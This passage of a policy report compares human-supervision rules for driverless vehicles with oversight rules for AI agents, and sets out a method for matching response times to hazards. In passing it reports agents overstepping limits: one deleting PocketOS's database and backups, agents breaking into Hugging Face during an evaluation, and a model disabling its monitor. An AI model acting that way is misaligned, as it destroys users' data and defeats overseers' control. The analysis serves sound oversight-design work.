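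Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity. This is the organisation responsible for how the vehicle drives, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The other duties depend on whether the vehicle has a "user-in-charge".

A user-in-charge under the Act is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. This person does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", which requires the person to take control. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* that this immunity has exceptions, such as after a transition demand.

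Under German law, by contrast, anyone who activates a Level 3 system remains the driver but may turn away from the traffic. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when the conditions for using the system obviously no longer hold. The difference has little practical effect for now, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

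The Act provides for a licensed operator on journeys with no user-in-charge, such as when a taxi is empty or carries only passengers. The law firm CMS, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, says this operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An operator that fails to meet its licensing requirements can face civil sanctions, including fines. Taylor Wessing expects the operator to typically be the manufacturer.

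The duty to detect problems goes further than the German supervisor's duty to respond to the vehicle's signals. If a taxi wrongly treats a school bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, it sends no request, but the operator still has to detect the problem. The operator doesn't have to assign a person to each vehicle. It could use software, staff or both, as long as this satisfies the licence.

The Act sets no staffing ratio or response time, so much depends on the regulations and on the conditions that its licensing chapter allows regulators to attach to each licence. The licensing provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. On that timetable, operator licensing is not yet in force in late 2026.

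In the UK, trials can take place under existing law and a non-statutory government code of practice. Under the code, a safety driver or safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, should be ready and able to take control. A UK developer can therefore have a test supervisor work remotely, whereas the German testing rule would require someone on site. The British approach is more flexible, but a remote supervisor's ability to intervene depends on a data link that may be as untested as the vehicle.

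### European and UN rules for the vehicle

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it provides for a "remote intervention operator" where the vehicle's safety concept relies on one. The operator can switch off the driving system, request a safety stop or confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes, but may not drive the vehicle. The system continues to do the driving.

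The role resembles that of Germany's technical supervisor. Germany's Road Traffic Act accepts EU approval in place of a German operating permit, but the operator would still need approval for the driving area and have to fill the supervisor role, because the EU regulation covers vehicle approval and does not settle who pays after a crash. As of May 2026, EU approval for Level 4 vehicles covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, a limit the European Commission justified partly by the small number of vehicles available.

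Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal that uses the EU's term "remote intervention" a little differently. It would reserve the term for orders that override the driving system without steering the vehicle, such as starting a safe stop, releasing the vehicle to continue or sounding its horn. By that definition, a German supervisor intervenes by switching the system off and assists by approving a manoeuvre. One person can do both within a minute, so an employer would need to train supervisors for both.

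The terms are not settled at the United Nations either. Shi and colleagues mention an informal document from 2024 in which the UN's road-traffic forum discussed "remote management", using the term to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance. Other researchers use the same term for non-driving work, such as dispatching vehicles. A different UN forum, which sets vehicle standards, prepared a regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in mid-2026. Such regulations set the requirements for vehicle approval and leave rules on who must staff the control room largely to national law.

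### Japan's supervisor and China's safety officers

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation", which is Level 4 driving without a driver. The operator needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or work remotely using equipment that transmits pictures and sound.

A remote supervisor's duty to watch means checking that this equipment is working and immediately ending the automated operation if it is not. The supervisor does not drive, so the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself when it can no longer meet its operating conditions. After a crash, the supervisor has duties such as alerting the emergency services, and someone must go to the scene if the supervisor is working remotely. California will not require companies to send a technician until 2028.

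Japan's rule requires the remote supervisor to check the equipment. Without this check, a supervisor who receives no alerts could conclude that all is well when the connection has failed. The check makes a lack of alerts more informative, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor notices what is on the screen.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 under which automated taxis generally carry a safety officer. If the city government consents, fully automated taxis in designated areas may instead use remote safety officers, at least one for every three vehicles. California lawmakers considered the same ratio but dropped it.

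### Texas and the US federal government

Texas, where the Waymo taxi passed the school bus, long regulated driverless vehicles lightly. A 2017 state law treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even when the owner was not in the vehicle. The police could therefore hold someone responsible for a violation, but the law did not require anyone to supervise the vehicle. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The regulations followed incidents in which robotaxis had blocked emergency crews.

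The federal government has focused on vehicle equipment. On July 30, 2026, it cleared Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, but still needs state and local approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. Its administrator said the agency was still creating performance requirements for autonomous vehicles.

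These equipment decisions also affect supervision. California can order a company to put a test driver back in a vehicle after something goes wrong. If the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, that driver could do little to take over unless the company had installed other controls. The vehicle's ability to stop by itself and the quality of the remote arrangement then matter more.

### A responsible person or a licensed organisation

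The table gives each regime's answers to the four questions. "Safe stop" means reaching a minimal risk condition or its equivalent.

| Regime | Must a person watch? | Does that person drive? | What must the vehicle do unaided? | Who answers in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless testing | No, but the company must monitor the vehicle | A remote driver does; a remote assistant does not | Handle its own fallback | The manufacturer, as permit holder |
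| Germany, autonomous operation | No; the supervisor responds to signals | No | Make a safe stop at its limits, on a lost link or when switched off | The keeper for damage; the supervisor and manufacturer for their own duties |
| Germany, remote driving | Yes, throughout | Yes, one vehicle at a time | Make a safe stop if the link, a driving system or the driver's attention fails | The remote driver, as driver; the keeper for damage |
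| UK, user-in-charge | No, but the user must respond to a transition demand | Only after taking control | Drive safely and legally | The self-driving entity; the user after taking control |
| UK, no user-in-charge (planned) | No fixed person; the operator must detect problems | Not while the vehicle drives itself | Drive safely and legally | The self-driving entity for the driving; the licensed operator for oversight |
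| EU approval | Only if the safety concept relies on it | No | Make a safe stop | Mainly a matter for national law |
| Japan | The supervisor must check the monitoring equipment | No | Make a safe stop when it can't meet its conditions | The permit holder; the supervisor for personal duties |

These laws differ mainly in who holds the duty to supervise. Germany and Japan require a particular person with duties of their own, while the UK plans to license an organisation and let it arrange the work. A law can require a particular person without relying on that person's reflexes. Germany demands as much of the vehicle as any regime in the table, and if the supervisor failed to answer a request, the vehicle could remain safe, at least if it had stopped in a good place.

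A named supervisor gives regulators someone whose qualifications they can check and whose decisions they can trace. But the supervisor may be blamed for poor camera images or an excessive workload, which the employer controls. German law reduces this risk by not requiring the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre when the data are too poor to judge it, and by making the vehicle's keeper compensate victims regardless of fault.

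Licensing an organisation puts the duty on the party that decides how many people to hire, what they see and when the software alerts them. It also suits shift work, where a problem may begin under one person and end under another. But "general responsibility" for detecting problems is hard to enforce until a regulator specifies which problems the operator must detect and how quickly. Without those requirements, a company with one tired employee watching 200 vehicles could claim to be meeting the duty until one of them crashed.

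## What current rules ask of the people who oversee AI agents

A company needs a permit to test a driverless car on a public road, which lets the regulator decide who must be in the seat, but it generally doesn't need anyone's permission to test an AI agent on its own computers. Most rules on human oversight of AI cover products already in use, and lawmakers have only recently begun to address what developers do before release.

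### What the EU requires of an overseer

The most detailed duties are in the EU's AI Act, which reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to:

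- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide by the compliance firm Compliance Kit. Authority matters because an employee who sees an agent going wrong but needs a manager's approval to stop it can't oversee it effectively.

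This overseer resembles Germany's technical supervisor, but the Act is less specific about how the person works. It sets no minimum experience or response time and does not require continuous watching. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act specifies a number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data, where two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it.

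The list of abilities fits a system that makes recommendations better than it fits an agent. A recruiter can disregard a recommendation before it affects anyone, but an agent's output is often an action that has already happened. A person who approves each action can still refuse. An on-call responder can only undo actions that are reversible, and may not have time to stop the others. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. The Act doesn't specify which arrangement a provider should choose for an agent.

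Under Article 14, the stop procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, but the Act does not define that state. German law defines the equivalent state for vehicles, whereas an AI provider has to work out what counts as safe for an agent that has moved half of a customer's files. Stopping the agent at that point may leave the files in a worse condition than letting it finish.

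The provision on automation bias requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but it sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. A company might argue that a warning on the screen and an hour of training are enough to comply.

Many agents will not be subject to these duties. A coding agent that maintains an ordinary company's software is probably not high-risk, because that use is not on the Act's list. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

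### Tests before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists research, development and prototyping before release as exempt. Vehicle law tends to do the opposite. In Germany, for example, the duty to watch is strictest during development.

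The exclusion makes sense for software that can't affect anyone outside the laboratory, but less so for an agent with an internet connection. Such an agent can damage a stranger's computer during a test, as agents from several companies did in 2026.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. When a provider tests a system for one of the listed high-risk uses this way, Article 60 requires that suitably qualified people with the necessary capacity, training and authority oversee the test. These people are the Act's nearest equivalent to test drivers. Article 60 also requires that the system's decisions can be reversed and disregarded.

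However, Article 60 would be hard to apply to a coding agent that unexpectedly escapes its test environment, because the developer planned a simulated test and the agent probably has no high-risk purpose. A developer may therefore not need qualified overseers to run hacking exercises with an agent much more capable than a recruitment agent, even though it would need them to test the recruitment agent on real applicants.

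Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues in a memorandum that the Act applies once a company deploys a system, whether to customers or to its own staff. On this reading, the Act doesn't cover training and experiments before any deployment. An agent could therefore be outside the Act during a training run and come under it the next day, when the company uses it to fix its own code. Apollo Research acknowledges that some uncertainties remain. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

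For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from development. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life and lists loss of control as one of the risks. It also calls for companies to clearly assign responsibility for managing these risks and for checking how they are managed. These are organisational roles, so the code leaves the company to decide whether anyone watches a particular agent test. Because Article 2(8) mentions models as well as systems, it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce the duties for a model that the company never releases or uses.

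### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. "Frontier" models are the most advanced models, trained with very large amounts of computing power. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States* that the act mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

SB 53 requires the developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This could cover an agent that disables its monitor while working on the company's code. But the developer decides what its oversight consists of. It could commit to a trained person on every shift or to an automated monitor that no person supervises, as long as it publishes the approach and follows it.

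California's driverless-car rules also let companies propose their own remote arrangements, but the DMV must review them before testing starts. SB 53 does not require a developer to get its framework approved before training a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Audits should make it harder for a company to promise oversight and then not provide it, but they are less useful if the company never promised that a person would watch its tests.

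California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to fast-track both. An auditor could examine how a company monitors its agents, but would not normally be the person who stops an agent.

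### The White House accord

Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company commits to internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developer intends) "during training and deployment". The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

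Three further layers sit above these controls. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and both report to an independent committee of the board.

All three layers check the monitoring rather than the agent. Japan's rule that remote supervisors must check their equipment has a similar purpose. But the accord allows the monitoring itself to be fully automated. A company could satisfy the text with a classifier that reads every action, a team that tests the classifier, and an auditor who reviews the team's results. It would not need anyone on duty overnight to respond to the classifier's alerts.

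The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on some dates on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then. Those standards could still specify who responds to an alert and how quickly.

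Voluntary technical standards offer some guidance on oversight. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations define and document their processes for human oversight. The UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security tells developers to build in ways for people to oversee a system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. A company could probably follow all three and still let an agent run overnight with nobody on call.

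### What applies to an internal test

The table shows what the main instruments require when a developer tests an agent on its own systems. "Time to respond" means a deadline for someone to react to the agent, not for reporting an incident to the authorities.

| Instrument | Does it cover an internal agent test? | Must a qualified person watch? | Time to respond | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
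| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | No continuous watch; a competent overseer for high-risk systems in use | None set | A halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define |
| AI Act, real-world testing | Only if the provider tests a high-risk system outside the laboratory | Qualified people must oversee the test | None set | None set, but decisions must be reversible |
| EU code of practice | Indirectly, through risk assessment during development | No | None set | None set |
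| California's SB 53 | Through the company's framework for internal use | No | None set | None set |
| White House accord | Yes, during training | No; a team must check the controls | None set | None set |

Only one of these rules requires qualified people for a test, and it is unlikely to cover a coding agent. The rules that come closest to covering an ordinary internal test don't require a qualified person to watch it. A developer can fill this gap by committing to qualified monitoring in its own framework, and SB 53 then gives the state some power to enforce that commitment. But a developer that writes nothing about who watches its tests may not be breaking any of these rules.

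This doesn't mean that lawmakers should require someone to watch every test. A developer may run thousands of short tests in a day, most of them on agents that can only solve arithmetic problems. A rule would have to specify the tests in which an agent could do damage, such as those with internet access or with safeguards switched off, and none of the instruments in the table does this.

Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models. Extending existing duties to internal tests would not by itself provide supervision, because SB 53 and the accord already apply inside the company and mostly require documents, controls and checks on those controls.

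### Bills before Congress

Federal law does not yet fill the gap. According to Newsday, a June 2026 executive order lets the government spend up to a month before public release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, but developers can decline. By the time of this vetting, the developer has already done much of its own testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a covered incident, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The bill covers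 only systems that a company offers to third parties.

The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. That breach began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A regulator could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer "structured testing", but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill. Being able to shut a system down also doesn't help much unless someone notices that it needs to be shut down.

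Three further bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before companies could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations.

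The third is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that two Democrats and a Republican released on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

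That power comes closer than the others to letting a regulator require a person to oversee an agent during development. Much would depend on what the centre specified, because "meaningful" oversight could mean a researcher who approves each experiment before it starts, someone who watches while it runs, or a manager who reads a summary at the end of the week. Only the person watching could notice an agent leaving its test environment. If the evaluators arrive just before internal deployment, an agent may already have spent weeks acting in training runs.

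Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, or until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that supporters will struggle to pass the draft even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

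California may move sooner. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An outside check of the shutdown protocol would help show whether stopping an agent leaves its work in a safe state. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

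### What developers have offered

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also wants risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. He suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

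An evaluator with this kind of access could see problems that an annual auditor would miss, such as alerts that nobody answers. But access doesn't oblige the evaluator to be present, and neither access nor such a duty gives them the authority to stop a run. The evaluator would resemble a test driver only if they followed the test as it happened and could halt it without asking the company's management. One evaluator could hardly do that for all of a large developer's tests, so the company would still need its own people.

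Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as Amodei's proposal. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is close to requiring a safety case before a developer moves to a more capable model. The case could include evidence on who monitors the agents and how fast they can stop one. The idea would work only if someone outside the company could reject a weak case, as the California DMV can for driverless cars.

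Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department halt an AI model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. This process may suit a decision to keep a product off the market, but it is far too slow and narrow for stopping an agent that is breaking into someone's server. The developer would have to stop the agent itself.

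David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. The objection is somewhat persuasive for audits and resident evaluators, but less so for Anthropic's own framework. According to Baker Botts, the framework would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Representative Greg Casar argues instead that slowing development is not enough, and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

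Oversight may also become harder as agents improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If that continues, even well-trained staff will struggle to meet a rule like Article 14, which requires the overseer to understand the system. Developers could still limit what an agent can access and make sure that someone can stop it, even if they can't fully explain its behaviour.

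## Deciding the person's role, the safe state and the time to respond

Few rules on vehicles or AI agents specify how quickly a person must respond when something goes wrong. Germany limits the signal delay in remote driving, and California makes companies answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but most other time limits are up to the company. A company can set them by comparing how soon each hazard would cause harm with how long a person needs to stop it. If the person would be too slow, the company needs another safeguard against that hazard.

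### Comparing the two times

The method has four steps:

1. List the hazards, including those that the system would not report by itself.
2. For each hazard, estimate the shortest plausible time between its first detectable sign and the harm.
3. Add up the time a person needs to notice the problem, connect to the system, understand the situation, decide what to do and have the action take effect.
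4. Give the hazard to a person only if it leaves more time than the person needs, with a margin to spare.

In short, a person can be responsible for a hazard only if:

time before harm > notice + connect + understand + decide + take effect

The designer should use the times of slow responders, because many of the people on duty will be slower than average. "Connect" includes any wait in a queue for help. "Notice" is the easiest to underestimate. If nobody is watching and no alarm goes off, it has no upper limit, and shortening the other four times won't help.

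The person's role determines which of these times are long. A test driver has no connection to wait for and should already understand the scene. An on-call responder may have to go through all five stages. Someone who approves single actions can take as long as necessary, because the action does not go ahead until they approve it.

### A car at 50 km/h

Suppose a remote driver is steering a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second. The delay between car and driver is 0.2 seconds, the German limit, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a pedestrian stepping into the road. Before the brakes engage, the car travels:

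13.9 × (0.2 + 1.5) ≈ 24 metres

Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 14 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car reaches them after 1.4 seconds, before it has begun to slow down. The car therefore has to brake for pedestrians by itself, even when the remote driver is attentive.

The delay accounts for less than 3 of the 24 metres. Halving it would save 1.4 metres, whereas a driver who reacts half a second sooner would save 7 metres. But delay also makes steering harder. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

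The vehicle companies' average one-way delays ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo reported 0.15 seconds for its assistants in the US and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. This difference is small compared with the time an assistant spends looking at the pictures.

### A deletion that takes one second

Suppose an AI agent can delete a customer's records in one second, and a reviewer needs a minute to see an alert, read what the agent is doing and stop it. The deletion would finish 59 seconds before the reviewer could stop it. Even a reviewer who needed only ten seconds would be too late, so the designer has to change how the deletion works.

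The two options are to make the agent wait for approval or to make the deletion reversible. For example, the system could hide the records at once but keep them for 30 days before erasing them, which gives the reviewer 30 days to respond instead of one second. The agent must not be able to erase the hidden copy too. At PocketOS, an agent erased the backups along with the data.

Approval is better for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. But it slows the agent down, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Making actions reversible therefore seems better wherever that is easy to do.

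Some harms build up from many small actions. If an agent sends one unwanted email per second and the reviewer takes a minute to stop it, about 60 emails go out. Limiting the agent to one email every 20 seconds reduces that to about three, even if the reviewer still takes a minute.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests three factors for deciding how much real-time control an agent needs: the stakes, whether someone can reverse the action, and what the agent's tools and memory let it do. It lists financial transactions, sent messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the storage system, so a designer should check whether the people on duty can restore the data.

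The table applies the method to four hazards. The times are illustrative.

| Hazard | Time before harm | Time the person needs | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h | 1.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds, plus braking | The car brakes by itself |
| A car detects roadworks it can't handle, a minute ahead | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | A remote assistant, with an automatic stop if nobody answers |
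| An agent deletes records | 1 second | 60 seconds | Approval beforehand, or a copy the agent can't reach |
| An agent slowly runs up a large computing bill | 5 hours | 15 minutes | An on-call responder and an automatic spending alarm |

### How long drivers take to resume control

The best evidence on response times comes from studies of people taking over the driving from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert, or from an event on the road, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean of 520 average times from these studies was 2.72 seconds.

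The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the study with the longest average, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues found that people generally take longer when they have more time, partly because they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, probably because the driver had to free their hands. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, and 1.19 seconds later if their eyes had been closed beforehand. Age had no consistent effect.

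A designer shouldn't simply put 2.72 seconds into the formula. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and many participants practised the takeover more than once. Studies also left out drivers who didn't respond at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average, and that their analysis cannot show how much time would be safe. The first touch of the brake may also be a bad decision, since drivers under time pressure in some studies responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

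*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and gives an idea of how much takeover times vary. In one experiment in dense traffic, young drivers took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed almost 6 seconds. But 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers took only 1.14 seconds on average, so simulator times may not match those on the road.

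Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget, the time between the alert and the point the system can't handle, as follows:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steer or brake properly. In the studies from which Liang and colleagues could calculate this buffer, the suggested budgets included an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 120 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so its sensors or maps would have to identify the problem at least that far ahead.

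The time budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early alert as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic. This seems sensible, but it requires the car to predict how fast a particular driver will respond, and some of the signals it could use, such as heart rate, are still unreliable.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

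Drivers can take hold of the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, point out that earlier advice to allow 3 to 5 seconds came from expert drivers who were just waiting to take over. Someone who has been typing or watching a video also has to find the vehicles, signs and obstacles and work out which matter. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) summarises earlier studies as calling for at least 7 to 10 seconds to do this safely.

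Remote staff are at a further disadvantage because they may be seeing the street for the first time, while a driver in the car has at least been travelling along the road. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that remote operators see the scene only through sensors and a screen, with delays in both directions. It also cites a 2001 study in which people observing by video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Seven to ten seconds is therefore probably a minimum for a remote assistant, although the figure comes from research on a different job.

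There is little direct evidence about remote staff. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) designed a screen for remote operators in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*. They found no published description of the steps in handing over a vehicle, so they asked nine experts to map them. They then tested their design on 36 people, who guided a car through a series of photographs by clicking on the road. This test can show whether the screen is easy to use, but it doesn't put people under the time pressure of real traffic.

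Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, studied trained remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas. Drivers' control of the car improved with experience up to 600 km. Their average speed rose mostly over the first 300 km and levelled off from 400 km, at about 21 to 25 km/h. At that speed, 600 km is about 26 hours of driving, so a company that times only its experienced drivers will underestimate how much time a new driver needs. The researchers measured braking, acceleration, steering and speed, but not the time to respond. Two of the three worked for Vay, the company whose system they studied.

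A company that relies on remote staff should therefore measure its own response times. It could send assistants unannounced practice requests from unfamiliar places and record how long they take to answer correctly, including at the end of a shift, when attention may have fallen. It could report the slowest times as well as the average in the safety case that California requires.

### When stopping is the wrong response

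If nobody answers in time, the system has to reach a safe state by itself. For a car this usually means stopping, but where and when it stops matters.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet beneath it. Staying still would have been much safer in this case, although pulling over is often the safest response to a minor crash because it clears the lane.

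A remote worker who got the taxi's alert would have needed to open the connection, find the right camera and realise that someone was under the car, all before it moved. The worker could have helped only if the car had been designed to stay put after hitting someone until a human confirmed it could move.

The Waymo taxi that hit a student in Santa Monica came closer to that sequence, because it stayed in the traffic lane until a remote assistant directed it to the curb. The student had only minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The stopped car was in the way for a while, but making sure that nobody was underneath it mattered more.

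Stopping can also be reasonable for one car but harmful when many cars do it together. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze without working traffic lights and blocked other cars. A dead traffic light affects every car that reaches it, so a safe state for one vehicle also needs checking for a hundred vehicles using it at once.

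The time formula helps here too, because a stopped vehicle may be in a new hazard. A car stopped on a freeway lane might have only seconds before another vehicle hits it, while a car parked on a quiet street can wait for hours. A state is safe enough only if it remains safe until someone can deal with it. A designer may therefore need several safe states, such as:

- stay still after hitting a person;
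- leave the lane after a sensor failure, if the remaining sensors can find a clear space;
- keep moving slowly until past a railway crossing or a tunnel;
- stop at once if the car can no longer tell what is in front of it.

The software has to choose correctly among these, which the Cruise taxi failed to do. When it is unsure whether it has hit a person, staying still unnecessarily is usually a less serious mistake than moving when it shouldn't, at least outside fast traffic.

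### What a paused agent leaves behind

Pausing an AI agent stops it from choosing its next action. It doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has already started.

An agent may have left a *running job* on another computer, such as a program that copies a database or sends messages from a list. That job can continue for hours after the agent stops. The agent may also have scheduled a task for later in the night, which will still start.

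It may also leave *open credentials*, which are passwords, keys or temporary access tokens that let a program use an account. They remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. If the agent has written a key into a file or sent it to another program, anyone who finds the key can use the account.

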